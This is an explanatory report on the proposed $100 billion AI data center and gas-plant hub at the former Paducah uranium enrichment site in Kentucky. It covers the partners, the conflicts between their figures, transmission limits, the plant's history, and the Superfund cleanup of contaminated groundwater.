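# The NextEra and Brookfield plan for an AI data center campus at the Paducah uranium site in Kentucky

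## What was announced and who would do what

The Paducah American Energy Hub is a proposed data center campus in McCracken County, in far western Kentucky, supported by a gas-fired power plant and large batteries. The data center would stand on the Paducah Site, about 3,550 acres of federal land that include a former uranium enrichment plant. The US Department of Energy, the investment firm Brookfield, the power company NextEra Energy and three local utilities announced the plan on July 29, 2026. They expect it to cost $100 billion, all of it private money, and to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

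Most of the figures in circulation come from two press releases, one from the companies and one from the U.S. Department of Energy. According to the companies' joint release, NextEra Energy's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026), the campus, not counting the power plant and batteries, could draw up to 1.8 gigawatts (GW) from the grid. NextEra would build up to 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of battery storage, which would charge from the grid and discharge later. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) adds that NextEra plans to upgrade existing transmission equipment. It also describes Paducah as part of the American Energy Hubs initiative, which aims to turn former Department of Energy sites over to power production and industry. The department had announced a similar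 hub at its Portsmouth Site in Ohio in March.

Only the data center has a settled location. Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* places the power plant and the batteries "nearby", with exact locations still to come. A fact sheet from the Paducah American Energy Hub allots 600 acres to the data center, 200 to the gas plant and 300 to the batteries, though buildings and equipment would cover only part of each. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (August 4, 2026) puts the development on about 785 acres of leased federal land. No combination of the fact sheet's figures adds up to 785, and the department did not break its figure down.

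### The parties

The Department of Energy would lease land to Brookfield and keep the title. It picked Brookfield and NextEra after a November 2025 Request for Offers, which invited companies to propose data centers and power projects at Paducah. The department is also still cleaning up the old plant. *$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed around Paducah* (2026), a report by the local public radio station WKMS, gives 2065 as the end date for the cleanup, decades after construction would finish.

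Brookfield, a New York-based investment firm with more than $1 trillion under management, would build, finance and operate the data center at Paducah. It invests for institutions and individuals in infrastructure, energy, real estate, private equity and credit. According to the question sheet, the computers at the site will work for "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies", but no such company is named in the July documents.

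NextEra Energy, of Juno Beach, Florida, owns Florida Power & Light, the largest electric utility in the United States. Its subsidiary NextEra Energy Resources, which develops power plants and batteries across the country, would do the work in Kentucky. NextEra would build and own the gas plant and the batteries, and it intends to add them in stages as the campus grows.

The campus would buy its electricity at retail from Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative, not from NextEra. Jackson Purchase is a non-profit utility in Paducah owned by its customers, who number a little more than 23,000 in six counties. It would get the power from Big Rivers Electric Corporation, a generation and transmission cooperative, which supplies wholesale power to the three local cooperatives that own it. Jackson Purchase is one of the three, and together they serve more than 120,000 homes, farms and businesses in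 western Kentucky. Neither July release explains the terms on which NextEra's output would reach Big Rivers.

Neither cooperative has served a customer as large as the campus would be. Big Rivers has 1,114 megawatts available, including what it buys under contract from a federal power agency. The campus could use 1,800 megawatts, over one and a half times as much. That partly explains why the partners talk so much about protecting ratepayers, the ordinary customers who pay a utility's regulated prices. They have tied the project to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the Trump administration's pledge that data centers pay for the power and grid equipment they need. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (PSC), the state regulator, must approve the contract for supplying the campus.

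Paducah Power System, the city's utility, has the vaguest role. It serves about 22,500 customers and runs a fiber network in the region. The companies call it a "community supporter" and the department calls it a "community partner", but neither says what it would do. Based on the announcement, it would not supply power to the campus or money to the project.

### What the gigawatts measure

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is supplied. One gigawatt can run about 750,000 homes at any given moment, according to an estimate reported by WKMS, so the campus at its full 1.8 GW would draw about as much power as 1.35 million homes. Supplying one gigawatt for an hour delivers one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of energy, so the campus would use about 43 GWh in a full day at 1.8 GW.

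The 2.6 GW in the announcement is the rate at which the batteries could discharge. The two releases and the fact sheet don't give the batteries' size in gigawatt-hours, so nobody can tell from these documents whether they would last one hour at that rate or eight.

The project's only new source of electricity is the gas plant, at up to 2 GW. The largest figure in the companies' release, "up to 4.6 GW of dedicated generation resources", adds the batteries' capacity to the gas plant's. Batteries only store electricity that a power plant has already generated, and they lose some of it in charging and discharging. With the campus drawing 1.8 GW, the gas plant at full output leaves a margin of 0.2 GW, rather than the 2.8 GW that the 4.6 GW figure would suggest.

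One of the plan's main selling points is surplus power. The U.S. Department of Energy expects generation and storage together to exceed the campus's needs, with the excess flowing to the regional grid and lowering bills. Batteries can help the grid through short periods of tight supply, but a lasting surplus has to come from the gas plant. That surplus would be larger whenever the campus ran below its maximum. The plan allows a gas plant of "up to 2 GW", but if NextEra built one even a tenth smaller, there would be no surplus when the campus ran at its maximum. The fact sheet more carefully credits the surplus to the gas plant alone.

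The campus would have up to 1.8 GW of utility capacity, which is the most power it could draw from the grid for all purposes. Its compute capacity, the power available to the computing equipment, would be over 1.2 GW. The difference of up to 0.6 GW has to cover cooling, losses in transformers and power supplies, and any reserve Brookfield wants to hold, but the July releases don't include a breakdown. A Reuters story, which ran as BNN Bloomberg's *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site* (2026), mistakenly describes the 1.8 GW as electricity the project could supply to the grid rather than draw from it.

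### Where the documents disagree

The department and the companies announced the project on the same day, but their figures differ slightly. The project's website, NextEra Energy Resources' *Paducah American Energy Hub*, gives a third set.

| | U.S. Department of Energy, July 29 | NextEra Energy, joint release | Fact sheet (Paducah American Energy Hub) and website (NextEra Energy Resources) |
|---|---|---|---|
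| Completion | 2031 | 2032 | 2032 as a target |
| Investment | more than $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion, as an estimate |
| Rank in Kentucky's history | one of the largest investments | the largest | one of the largest private investments |
| Gas-fired generation | 2 GW | up to 2 GW | up to 2 GW |
| Construction jobs | about 8,000 | about 8,000 | more than 8,000 |
| Permanent jobs | 600 | 600 | more than 600 |

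The companies' completion date of 2032 looks more plausible than the department's 2031. The fact sheet has the first parts of the project starting as early as 2028 but the gas plant no earlier than 2032, so a project completed in 2031 would lack its power plant. The joint release gives 2032 as the year the campus will be "fully constructed", which makes it less likely that the department meant the end of construction and the companies the start of operation. The department repeated 2031 in its August 4 article, so the date was probably not a slip. Even 2032 is optimistic for the gas plant, because the fact sheet says "as early as" and gives no latest date.

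The money is murkier. The department's "more than $100 billion" had shrunk to a plain "$100 billion" by August 4, and Congressman Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican whom the department quoted in its July release, had used the plain figure from the start. Stanciuc (2026), in *NextEra and Brookfield plan a $100bn data campus in Kentucky*, citing Bloomberg, had "up to $100bn", which turns a minimum into a maximum. These differences would hardly matter if it were clear what the $100 billion pays for, and it isn't. (None of the July documents splits the sum between the data center and the power equipment.)

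Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, gave differing accounts of what the $100 billion covers. In the joint release he called Paducah "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure", which suggests a program that starts in Kentucky and continues elsewhere. At the event on the site, WKMS reported, he described the $100 billion as the first phase of Brookfield's plans in western Kentucky, which suggests a sum for Paducah alone, with more to follow. Brookfield also has a separate AI fund that Stanciuc puts at $100 billion, so Flatt may have mixed up the two.

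The project website marks the $100 billion figure with an asterisk, and the note reads "Estimated over first 20 years of the project." If the note is taken literally, the figure could include replacing the computers several times over two decades, and the cost of building everything by 2032 would be well below $100 billion. But the same asterisk appears on the 2032 completion date and the 1.8 GW figure, where "over first 20 years" makes little sense, so it may be a general disclaimer for every number on the page. The safest reading is that $100 billion is a round estimate of total private investment over a period the partners have not specified.

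The Paducah figure, though a round number, is more than fifty times the $1.76 billion planned for a laser enrichment plant next door. Earlier in 2026, that plant was considered the biggest private investment western Kentucky had seen.

The job numbers differ only in whether "about" or "more than" precedes them, and the fact sheet uses both for the construction jobs. A later video note from the U.S. Department of Energy, *$100B Paducah Investment to Create Energy Infrastructure, 8,600 Jobs* (August 25, 2026), is more misleading because the total in its title combines temporary construction jobs with permanent ones. The partners have not explained whether 8,000 people would be on the site at once or in total over the years of construction.

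### What kind of commitment this is

By July 29 the department had chosen two developers, and the developers had said they intended to go ahead. The binding contracts that follow a selection, such as the lease, still had to be negotiated and signed. The companies said in their release that the project was "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation".

The question sheet is the clearest of the papers about how tentative the plan is. It calls the hub a "proposed project" that is "still in its early stages", and it uses the conditional for what Brookfield would build and what NextEra and Big Rivers would supply. It also lists work the developers had yet to finish, including the technical and environmental studies, an analysis of the gas plant's water source, and a noise assessment. Regulators would have to review both facilities before either could draw water.

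Other accounts made the project sound more certain. E&E News reported in the summary line of *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) that the hub "will be built" at Paducah, and by late August the U.S. Department of Energy said companies "are investing" the $100 billion. Barr went furthest, thanking Energy Secretary Chris Wright for securing "a long-term commitment from the federal government to back this project." The two releases describe a selection and a plan to lease land for a project that private companies would pay for, and neither describes such a federal commitment.

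*NextEra Energy secures $5.7B to support federal energy 'hub' projects* (Penrod, 2026) reports that NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, told investors on October 21 that the company had definitive agreements for three federally backed hubs, two of them in Texas and Pennsylvania. *NextEra Energy Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), a less detailed summary of the same results, places all three in those two states, which would leave Paducah out. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no signed lease for the Paducah Site.

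## What the uranium plant did and what equipment it left behind

The Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant enriched uranium from 1952 to 2013, first for nuclear weapons and later for power stations. At its peak it used far more electricity than the campus would. In their joint release, NextEra Energy and its partners present what remains as a head start, calling the site "already equipped with transmission capacity, water infrastructure, fiber connectivity, roads and land". That description was fair while the plant was running, but the Department of Energy has now shut down all four switchyards that supplied the plant and has planned since 2020 to remove them.

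### How gaseous diffusion works

Enriching uranium means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, but most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to use their difference in weight, which is little more than 1%, to separate them.

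Operators first combine the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns into a gas when gently heated. All natural fluorine atoms weigh the same, so a molecule's weight depends only on its uranium isotope. A molecule weighs 349 atomic mass units with uranium-235 and 352 with uranium-238. At any given temperature, the lighter molecules move slightly faster on average. Compressors push the gas against a barrier full of microscopic pores, and because the lighter molecules strike it more often, a slightly larger share of them gets through. The gas on the far side is then a little richer in uranium-235, and the gas left behind is a little poorer.

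One pass through a stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. Average molecular speed varies with the inverse square root of mass, which limits the separation factor for a single stage to √(352/349), or about 1.0043. A plant therefore has to repeat the step in a long chain called a cascade, in which the enriched gas moves up to the next stage and the depleted gas returns to the one before.

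The gains multiply from stage to stage. Natural uranium has a uranium-235 to uranium-238 ratio of 0.711 to 99.289, or 0.00716. Uranium enriched to 4% has a ratio of 4 to 96, or 0.0417, which is 5.82 times as high. Since ln 5.82 ÷ ln 1.0043 is about 410, a plant needs at least about 410 ideal stages to reach 4%.

A real plant needs more than 410 stages, because that ideal figure assumes that only a very small fraction of the gas crosses each barrier. If half of it crosses, the remaining gas loses lighter molecules along the way, the gain per stage drops to about 0.3%, and the number of stages rises to almost 600. Real barriers also perform worse than theory predicts, and operators add more stages to recover uranium-235 from the waste stream. Paducah had 1,812 stages in five buildings, but for years it only partly enriched the uranium and sent it to plants in Ohio and Tennessee for further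 enrichment.

Most of the electricity goes into the compressors. Gas loses pressure each time it crosses a barrier, so every stage has to compress it again. Depleted gas also keeps returning to earlier stages, so the cascade processes the same uranium many times before any of it leaves as product. Compression heats the gas, and nearly all the electricity ends up as heat that the plant has to remove. Paducah held 3,856 tonnes of refrigerant for this, in one of the largest refrigeration systems known. A data center also needs cooling and a large, steady supply of electricity, because its computers turn that electricity into heat.

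### The plant's working life and its power supply

The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, chose the site, a former Second World War munitions plant, in October 1950. According to the Department of Energy's *Paducah Background*, a commercial operator leased and ran the enrichment plant from 1993 until 2013, then returned it to the department. By the end, it was the last government-owned enrichment plant operating in the United States, according to the department's history of the site.

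The plant's electricity demand peaked at 3,040 megawatts (MW), about 1.7 times the campus's planned maximum of 1,800 MW. This heavy power use largely explains why the plant closed. In 1984 it could produce 11.3 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, a year. A full year at peak demand would have used about 26,600 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit. Gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning, need only about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. The Department of Energy's *Downsizing 'Atomic City'* (2021) notes that the industry had moved to more efficient technologies.

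The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, and Electric Energy, Inc. supplied the enrichment plant's electricity. TVA built its Shawnee coal plant nearby largely to meet this demand, and brought its ten units into service between 1953 and 1956. At one time the enrichment plant was TVA's third-largest customer, behind Nashville and Memphis, according to TVA's history of Shawnee.

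Part of that supply is gone. TVA still runs Shawnee but retired one of its ten units in June 2014, a year after enrichment stopped. Electric Energy's coal plant at Joppa, Illinois, across the Ohio River, closed in 2022. Shawnee's remaining output now goes to other customers, so the old power lines would not have 3,000 MW to deliver even if they were all intact.

### What happened to the switchyards

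A large industrial plant draws power from high-voltage lines through a switchyard, where transformers lower the voltage to a level its machines can use and circuit breakers isolate faults. Paducah had four switchyards, which together could handle up to 3,000 MW. After enrichment ended, the main work left at the site was cleanup, which was using about 12 MW by 2021.

The Department of Energy had to decide what to do with electrical equipment built for a load 250 times as large. Its *Wetland Assessment for Proposed Tennessee Valley Authority Substation and Associated Transmission Lines* (2019) described the system as nearly 70 years old and at the end of its useful life. The department considered upgrading the system but rejected that as "economically infeasible" because of its age and condition. Instead, TVA would build a 161-kilovolt substation on a gravel lot just east of the plant, supply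 up to 40 MW from it, and operate it for ten years.

The next job was to connect the site's 14-kilovolt network to the new substation. The Department of Energy's *C-531 Switchyard Bypass* (2020) describes the cable route through overhead raceways, underground ducts and bored tunnels. In early 2021 the department took the last of the four switchyards offline.

The Department of Energy also planned to remove the switchyard equipment. Its *Switchyard, Transmission Tower, and Auxiliary Equipment Dismantlement and Disposition* (2020) covers all unneeded electrical equipment above ground, including the main transformers, circuit breakers, overhead wires, and transmission towers in and near the yards. The estimated cost was $30 million to $35 million. Workers would leave the concrete foundations in place to avoid disturbing the soil, because the yards sit on top of old waste areas.

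On June 8, 2026, seven weeks before the data center announcement, the Department of Energy (2026) ruled that a revised version of this plan needed no further environmental review. Officials again described the equipment as "no longer needed". The equipment list had barely changed in six years, so most of the equipment may still have been standing, or someone may have reused the old text. The department didn't say how much was already gone.

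Officials decided against an upgrade in 2019, when they were looking for the cheapest way to supply 40 MW. A developer with billions to spend might decide differently, but rebuilding the switchyards would mean buying new transformers and breakers, and the developer would gain little from the old switchyards beyond their location. The department evidently had no plans to reuse the equipment, since it was still clearing it for scrap while choosing a developer.

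### What the remaining lines could carry

Local leaders were promoting the site's power infrastructure before any project existed to use it. In *Recommendation No. 25-01*, the Paducah Citizens Advisory Board urged the department to put AI data centers there. It attached a letter dated May 5, 2025, that listed power infrastructure among the region's "unique assets". Greg Grissom signed the letter as board chair of the local development agency. He is also chief executive of Jackson Purchase, the cooperative that would sell the campus its electricity.

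The most useful assets left are the power lines that ran past or into the plant. TVA had 161-kilovolt lines in corridors on both sides of the gravel lot, and the 2019 plan was to connect them to the new substation and keep the regional network intact without the old switchyards. Some disused towers in these corridors are on the removal list. The campus's wholesale supplier would be Big Rivers, a member of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the regional grid and power market. TVA runs a separate grid, so Big Rivers would need an agreement with TVA to use its lines. Otherwise, Big Rivers would have to bring in power over other lines.

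Bruce Wilcox, who heads the local development agency, told county officials that TVA, Kentucky Utilities, Big Rivers and NextEra all own transmission in the area, according to a meeting summary from Citizen Portal. If he was right about NextEra, the company's planned upgrade may partly involve its own lines.

The department's Request for Offers gives the best estimate of what the lines can carry. Barber (2025), in *Paducah data center solicitation issued by DOE*, reported that the department expected three power lines next to the 785-acre parcel to support more than 500 MW. The campus's planned maximum is much higher, and 500 MW would cover about 28% of it. The winning developers would also have to secure their own grid connections.

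An online summary of the files for the Department of Energy's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer* gives a smaller near-term figure. It puts the site's power use at about 10 MW, which could easily rise to 82 MW, with the potential for more than 500 MW for a data center. It also lists an electrical capacity of 3,000 MW but doesn't make clear that this was the capacity of switchyards the department had already shut down, so a developer skimming the files could greatly overestimate the power available.

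"More than 500 MW" could include some extra capacity, but probably not enough to reach 1,800 MW. A 161-kilovolt line typically carries a few hundred megawatts, and grid planners have to allow for one line failing. If the three lines run at that voltage, they would be expected to supply about 500 MW. Supplying 1,800 MW would take several more lines, or lines at a higher voltage.

LandGate, a company that sells data about land, gives a slightly higher number. It lists a Paducah substation 1.7 miles from the site that could supply up to 621 MW, and a Big Rivers line about a third of a mile away. These distances look doubtful because LandGate also puts the wastewater plant that serves the city of Paducah about a mile from the site, while the uranium plant is roughly ten miles west of the city. LandGate may have measured from the wrong place. Even if the substation's location is right, 621 MW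 is only about a third of what the campus could draw.

### The planned upgrade

The U.S. Department of Energy's July 29 announcement cited "existing transmission capacity" as an advantage of the site and included NextEra's plan to upgrade the transmission system. The department repeated both points on August 4. They are compatible if the existing lines serve only the first part of the campus. The Paducah American Energy Hub fact sheet gives 2028 as the earliest start date for the data center. The existing lines might carry a first phase of a few hundred megawatts if somebody builds a new substation and the grid has power to spare, but they could not carry the full 1,800 MW.

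So the companies overstated the condition of the site's infrastructure when they called it "ready to support a project of this magnitude". Their other claim, that it speeds up the start of work, is easier to defend. Existing corridors can reduce the work of acquiring land for new lines, and a few hundred megawatts is far more than most empty sites can offer. Big Rivers seems to expect a good deal of construction. Its chief executive, Don Gulley, referred in the joint release to "the infrastructure investments required for this project".

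The details of that construction are still unknown. Greater Paducah Economic Development, the local agency, promised enhancements to the regional transmission system in its *Paducah American Energy Hub Announcement* (2026) and said they would also help other development. But neither the agency nor the partners named a line, a voltage, a cost or a completion date. The missing date matters most, because new high-voltage lines often take years to permit and build, and a late line would delay the campus even if the data center and the gas plant were finished on time.

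### Fiber, roads and water

The partners have published even less about fiber. They haven't identified a cable at the site, its owner or its capacity. They may have Paducah Power System's regional network in mind. A shortage of fiber would be a much smaller problem than a shortage of transmission, since fiber is quicker and cheaper to install.

The old plant had its own roads, railroad, and water and sewage works. According to the Paducah American Energy Hub question sheet, the river water plant still exists and the project might reuse it. When the Department of Energy described a local study on bringing industry back to the site, planners had conceptual designs for public water and sewer lines but still had to discuss future power, road access and rail.

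The 785 acres intended for the data center are on the western side of the site, across the plant from TVA's new substation, and are not old factory floor. Barber reported that much of the parcel was licensed to the state wildlife agency for recreation. A developer would still have to bring roads, pipes and heavy power cables to much of it, although the question sheet calls the location "industrial-ready", which may be true of its zoning.

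## Cleaning up contaminated land while building on it

The 785 acres that the Department of Energy plans to lease are mostly open land but are part of a very large cleanup site. An industrial solvent and a radioactive metal, technetium-99, have spread through the groundwater under the uranium plant and past the site's boundary. About 200 buildings and other facilities still need decontamination or demolition, and tens of thousands of steel cylinders hold leftover uranium. The department publicly estimates that the work will end in 2065 and cost about $17 billion, but its internal data show 2070 and $24 billion. The first buildings of the campus could open before the department has chosen most of its final remedies.

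### How the groundwater became contaminated

Workers at the plant cleaned equipment with trichloroethene (TCE), a degreasing solvent that can cause cancer. They did much of this in the C-400 Cleaning Building. Large volumes of TCE leaked into the ground there and collected near two of the building's corners, National Driller (2005) reported. The plant stopped using TCE in the early 1990s, according to WKMS's *Groundwater Treatment Project Advances at Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2016).

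TCE is heavier than water and dissolves only slightly, so a large spill sinks through the soil and settles in pools. Groundwater flowing past a pool picks up a little TCE at a time, so a pool can contaminate it for decades. The federal limit for drinking water is 5 micrograms per liter, and a single gallon of TCE is enough to bring about 290 million gallons of water to that limit.

Technetium-99 is a by-product of nuclear reactors. It came to Paducah as an impurity in uranium that the government had recovered from used reactor fuel and wanted to enrich again. It dissolves easily, moves about as fast as the groundwater, and has a half-life of about 211,000 years.

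Both contaminants reached a layer of gravel and sand called the Regional Gravel Aquifer, where the water flows roughly north toward the Ohio River. They form three plumes. The northwest and northeast plumes extend beyond the federal land, and the southwest plume is smaller. In 2000 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated the contaminated groundwater at about 10 billion gallons.

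The Department of Energy supplied clean drinking water to neighbors after the contamination turned up in nearby wells in the late 1980s. It still pays for city water across a wide area north of the site and checks every year that nobody there is using a well. In 2024, groundwater under about 116 acres of that area outside federal property exceeded the TCE limit, according to the department's *Federal Facility Agreement Semiannual Progress Report* (2026). Private residents and businesses owned about 39 of those acres, down from 137 on the 2022 map. Part of that drop may come from redrawing the map, since mapmakers have to estimate the plume's edge between wells.

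### How the department pumps and treats the plume

Two treatment systems pump water out of the aquifer, clean it and release it into surface streams. Each blows air through the water so that the TCE evaporates. The northwest system also catches the TCE vapor in carbon filters and passes the water through resin beads that bind technetium.

| | Northwest system | Northeast system |
|---|---|---|
| In operation since | August 1995 | February 1997 |
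| Water treated through 2025 | 3.04 billion gallons | 2.45 billion gallons |
| Average rate, July to December 2025 | 198 gallons a minute | 174 gallons a minute |
| Average TCE in incoming water (micrograms per liter) | 75.5 | 8.1 at one well, 43.6 at the other |
| TCE in treated water (micrograms per liter) | below 1 | below 1 |
| TCE removed since the start | 4,079 gallons | 382 gallons |

The northwest system also cut technetium-99 from an average of 272 picocuries per liter to 39, against an operating goal of 900.

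The systems clean the water well, but they now remove very little solvent. The northwest system treated 52.5 million gallons in the second half of 2025. At the average concentration, that water held about 15 kilograms of TCE, or less than three gallons. The pumping is useful mainly because it keeps the plume from spreading.

Ending the contamination requires removing the pools of solvent that feed it. The department has had some success at the C-400 building, where it heated the ground with electricity to drive the solvent out. This removed about 3,570 gallons, nearly as much as the northwest system has in 30 years. Nobody knows exactly how much is left. The department reported no work on a final remedy for C-400 between October 2025 and March 2026 and scheduled none for the following six months. It has made that remedy part of a sitewide decision that it intends to propose by 2029.

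### The buildings and the cylinders

The plant had more than 500 facilities, according to *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant (PGDP) Groundwater, Kentucky*, a case study from ITRC, a coalition of state regulators. Before crews can demolish the huge process buildings, they have to remove the uranium-contaminated enrichment equipment. One building, C-333, had more than 500 converters, the large vessels that held the diffusion barriers. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that crews had removed 363 of these and were only starting on a second building, C-337.

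The Department of Energy's *Paducah Cleanup Progress*, an undated web page apparently from 2024, adds that about 3 million pounds of refrigerant remained at the site, roughly a third of what the plant once held. The department also has to decide where the rubble will go. One option is a new landfill at the site, which could take its first waste in fiscal year 2032, just as the companies hope to finish the campus. The site also has several old burial grounds, including one for uranium.

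The cylinders hold depleted uranium hexafluoride, the compound left over after enrichment. A standard large cylinder holds about 12 tonnes. If one leaks, the main danger is chemical, because the compound reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and poisonous gas. A plant at the site converts the material into uranium oxide, which is much more stable, and hydrofluoric acid, which industry can use.

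### What the cleanup will cost and when it will end

News reports about the campus have generally used the department's public estimate that the cleanup will cost $17 billion and end in 2065. In March 2026, GAO published figures from the department's own database as of November 2024. The estimate there for the "deactivation and decommissioning" of Paducah is $24 billion, up $3 billion since GAO's 2022 report, with an end date of September 2070. This activity also includes groundwater treatment and the general running of the site.

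The $7 billion gap is hard to interpret. GAO's figure is in 2024 dollars and includes an allowance for risks, while the department doesn't explain how it arrived at $17 billion. The two figures also may not cover exactly the same work. GAO found that headquarters and local offices gave it conflicting cost estimates for six of the 13 cleanup activities it examined nationwide, and that headquarters couldn't always explain why. Still, $24 billion and 2070 are the better figures to use because GAO states their basis and date. The 2070 date was already in the department's data in 2022.

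Even those figures may be too low. The department and its regulators haven't agreed on final remedies, and they have disagreed about how much radioactive material the site may discharge in its water. Officials also told GAO that the buildings, many from the 1950s, are getting more expensive to maintain while they wait for demolition. But the department expects to save time and money by combining 51 cleanup decisions into four.

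In 2000 the department expected to finish cleaning up Paducah by 2010 for about $1.3 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2000), which warned that the plan left out costly work. GAO later reviewed Paducah and its two sister plants and called the department's estimate of more than $28 billion in remaining costs unreliable and probably low. Even that estimate exceeded the cleanup fund's balance by at least $25 billion. Tim Walsh, who runs the department's cleanup office, has said he hopes to speed up work at its sites, but Exchange Monitor's *Final SRS, Hanford cleanups remain far into future* found no sign of a speedup in the fiscal 2027 budget request.

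### What the Superfund law requires

The 1980 Superfund law governs the cleanup of hazardous sites. Since 1994, Paducah has been on the law's National Priorities List, which includes some of the most seriously contaminated places in the country. Under a 1998 agreement, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Kentucky oversee the Department of Energy's cleanup work there.

The law makes it hard for a federal agency to sell contaminated land. Under section 120(h)(3)(A), the deed has to describe the hazardous substances and guarantee the government access for further cleanup. The government also has to promise in the deed that it has already done all the cleanup needed to protect people and the environment, and that it will do any more that proves necessary. An agency can still sell land with a long-running groundwater treatment system if EPA agrees that the system works properly. It can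 also sell before the cleanup is complete if EPA and the governor approve.

Leasing is much easier because the law exempts leases of any length from those two promises, so a company can build on land that the government hasn't finished cleaning. A separate law, the Hall Amendment, lets the department lease the land. For a site on the National Priorities List, the department must consult EPA on whether the lease is consistent with public safety and ask for its agreement. If EPA doesn't respond within 60 days, the department can go ahead with the lease.

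The department leased land to General Matter, which plans to enrich uranium on 100 acres of the site. The department sent regulators a package of environmental data in June 2025. Department of Energy (2025) correspondence shows that EPA had commented on an earlier draft, including on radiation risk. The parties signed the lease that August. The process took about four months, while a transfer of ownership can take a year or two, according to the Department of Energy.

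That difference may explain a change of plan for another piece of land. West Kentucky Star's *Reindustrialization of the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes an environmental survey of 188 acres in the southeast of the site, which the department planned to transfer first. By April 2026, according to its *CX-270955* (2026), the department intended to lease a 188-acre parcel, presumably the same one.

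The United States stays liable for the contamination it caused, whoever rents the land, but a tenant can also be liable under the Superfund law as the operator of a contaminated property. The law protects tenants who investigate the land beforehand and take reasonable care with whatever they find, though they can lose that protection if they spread old contamination or spill something new. Federal rules for leasing former nuclear weapons sites also let companies ask the Department of Energy to cover claims arising from its old contamination. The lease determines whether Brookfield gets this cover and who would pay if its builders hit contaminated soil.

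### Where the leased land lies

The Department of Energy's *CX-270971* (2026), a notice from May, describes the plan to lease about 785 acres, called Parcel B. The acreage matches the parcel in the Request for Offers, so this is almost certainly the land for the campus. The notice has no map. The department's most recent map of the plume, for 2024, is in *Trichloroethene and Technetium-99 Groundwater Contamination in the Regional Gravel Aquifer* (2025), but no public map appears to show the plume and the parcel together.

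The parcel is west of the plant and the two largest plumes run north from the plant, so most of the parcel probably lies beside them. Its northern end could overlap the northwest plume, and the side nearest the plant could overlap the southwest plume. The process buildings and cylinder yards are in and around the old plant, so they should be outside the parcel, but the department hasn't published the distances.

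The notice cites section 120(h)(3)(A), which covers land with a history of hazardous substances, rather than the provision for clean parcels. This is only weak evidence that the 785 acres are contaminated, because the notice for the 188 acres cites the same section and the wording may be standard.

### What digging and pumping could disturb

Most excavation for a data center is shallow and unlikely to reach the contaminated aquifer, which lies tens of feet down. Deep foundation piles are riskier because a badly sealed hole can let contaminants move down through the clay and silt above the aquifer. Builders could also hit polluted soil or forgotten waste, or damage the wells used to monitor the plume. In the southwest plume area, the department already requires a permit before anyone digs. If part of the campus stood over the plume, Brookfield would also have to keep TCE vapor from rising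 into the buildings.

Pumping groundwater could do more harm than digging, because a well draws water from all sides and can pull a plume off course. After the department moved the wells in its northeast cleanup system, it agreed with its regulators on target rates of 100 and 75 gallons a minute for the two wells. They review test results every quarter to check whether the pumping is spreading the contamination. Together, those wells draw about 250,000 gallons a day. The data center and the gas plant together could use just under 5 million gallons a day, about 20 times as much, according to WKMS.

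The plan is to take that water from the Ohio River, which would avoid most of the problem. Builders might still have to pump groundwater out of deep excavations for a while. Large areas of roof and pavement would also keep rain from soaking into the ground, which could slowly change how the groundwater flows.

Byron Gary, a senior attorney at the environmental and public health group Kentucky Resources Council, told the Associated Press the day after the announcement that any plan to build on the contaminated site or draw water from beneath it must be carefully executed (*Federal government to turn western Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*, West Kentucky Star). He also wants to make sure the department doesn't get around environmental law by skipping permits. The local group Protect McCracken County has objected that there is no independent study of the impact.

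Gary's concern about permits is reasonable. The department classed the 785-acre lease as a categorical exclusion, a type of action that normally needs no detailed environmental study. That is defensible for a lease alone, since signing one doesn't disturb the soil, but it would be much harder to defend for the construction of a 1.8 GW campus. The companies have promised environmental studies, but the department hasn't committed to a full environmental impact statement.

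### The two enrichment projects

Two companies want to bring uranium enrichment back to the area, and both would use depleted uranium left over from the old plant. It still contains some uranium-235, and a more efficient process can extract part of that at a profit if uranium prices are high enough.

General Matter, which has ties to the investor Peter Thiel, plans a $1.5 billion plant with about 140 permanent jobs. Its lease entitles it to at least 7,600 cylinders, according to the Department of Energy. The company is already allowed to prepare its 100 acres, but the department's *CX-271063* (2026) limits it to work such as clearing, grading, access routes and small temporary structures. It needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to enrich uranium. *Federal agency accepts license application for General Matter’s uranium enrichment operation* (Operle, 2026) reported that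 the NRC accepted the company's application in late October. Acceptance means only that the application is complete enough to review.

Global Laser Enrichment is further along. Its $1.76 billion plant next to the federal site would be the first in the world to enrich uranium with lasers on a commercial scale. The lasers are tuned to affect molecules containing uranium-235 more than the others, which makes them easier to separate. The department plans to supply about 25,000 cylinders. Exchange Monitor reported that the NRC has issued its final environmental impact statement for the plant but still has to decide on the license. A Kentucky environmental group petitioned to stop the licensing process. The NRC rejected the petition, and the group was appealing as of August, according to Operle (2026), *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process*.

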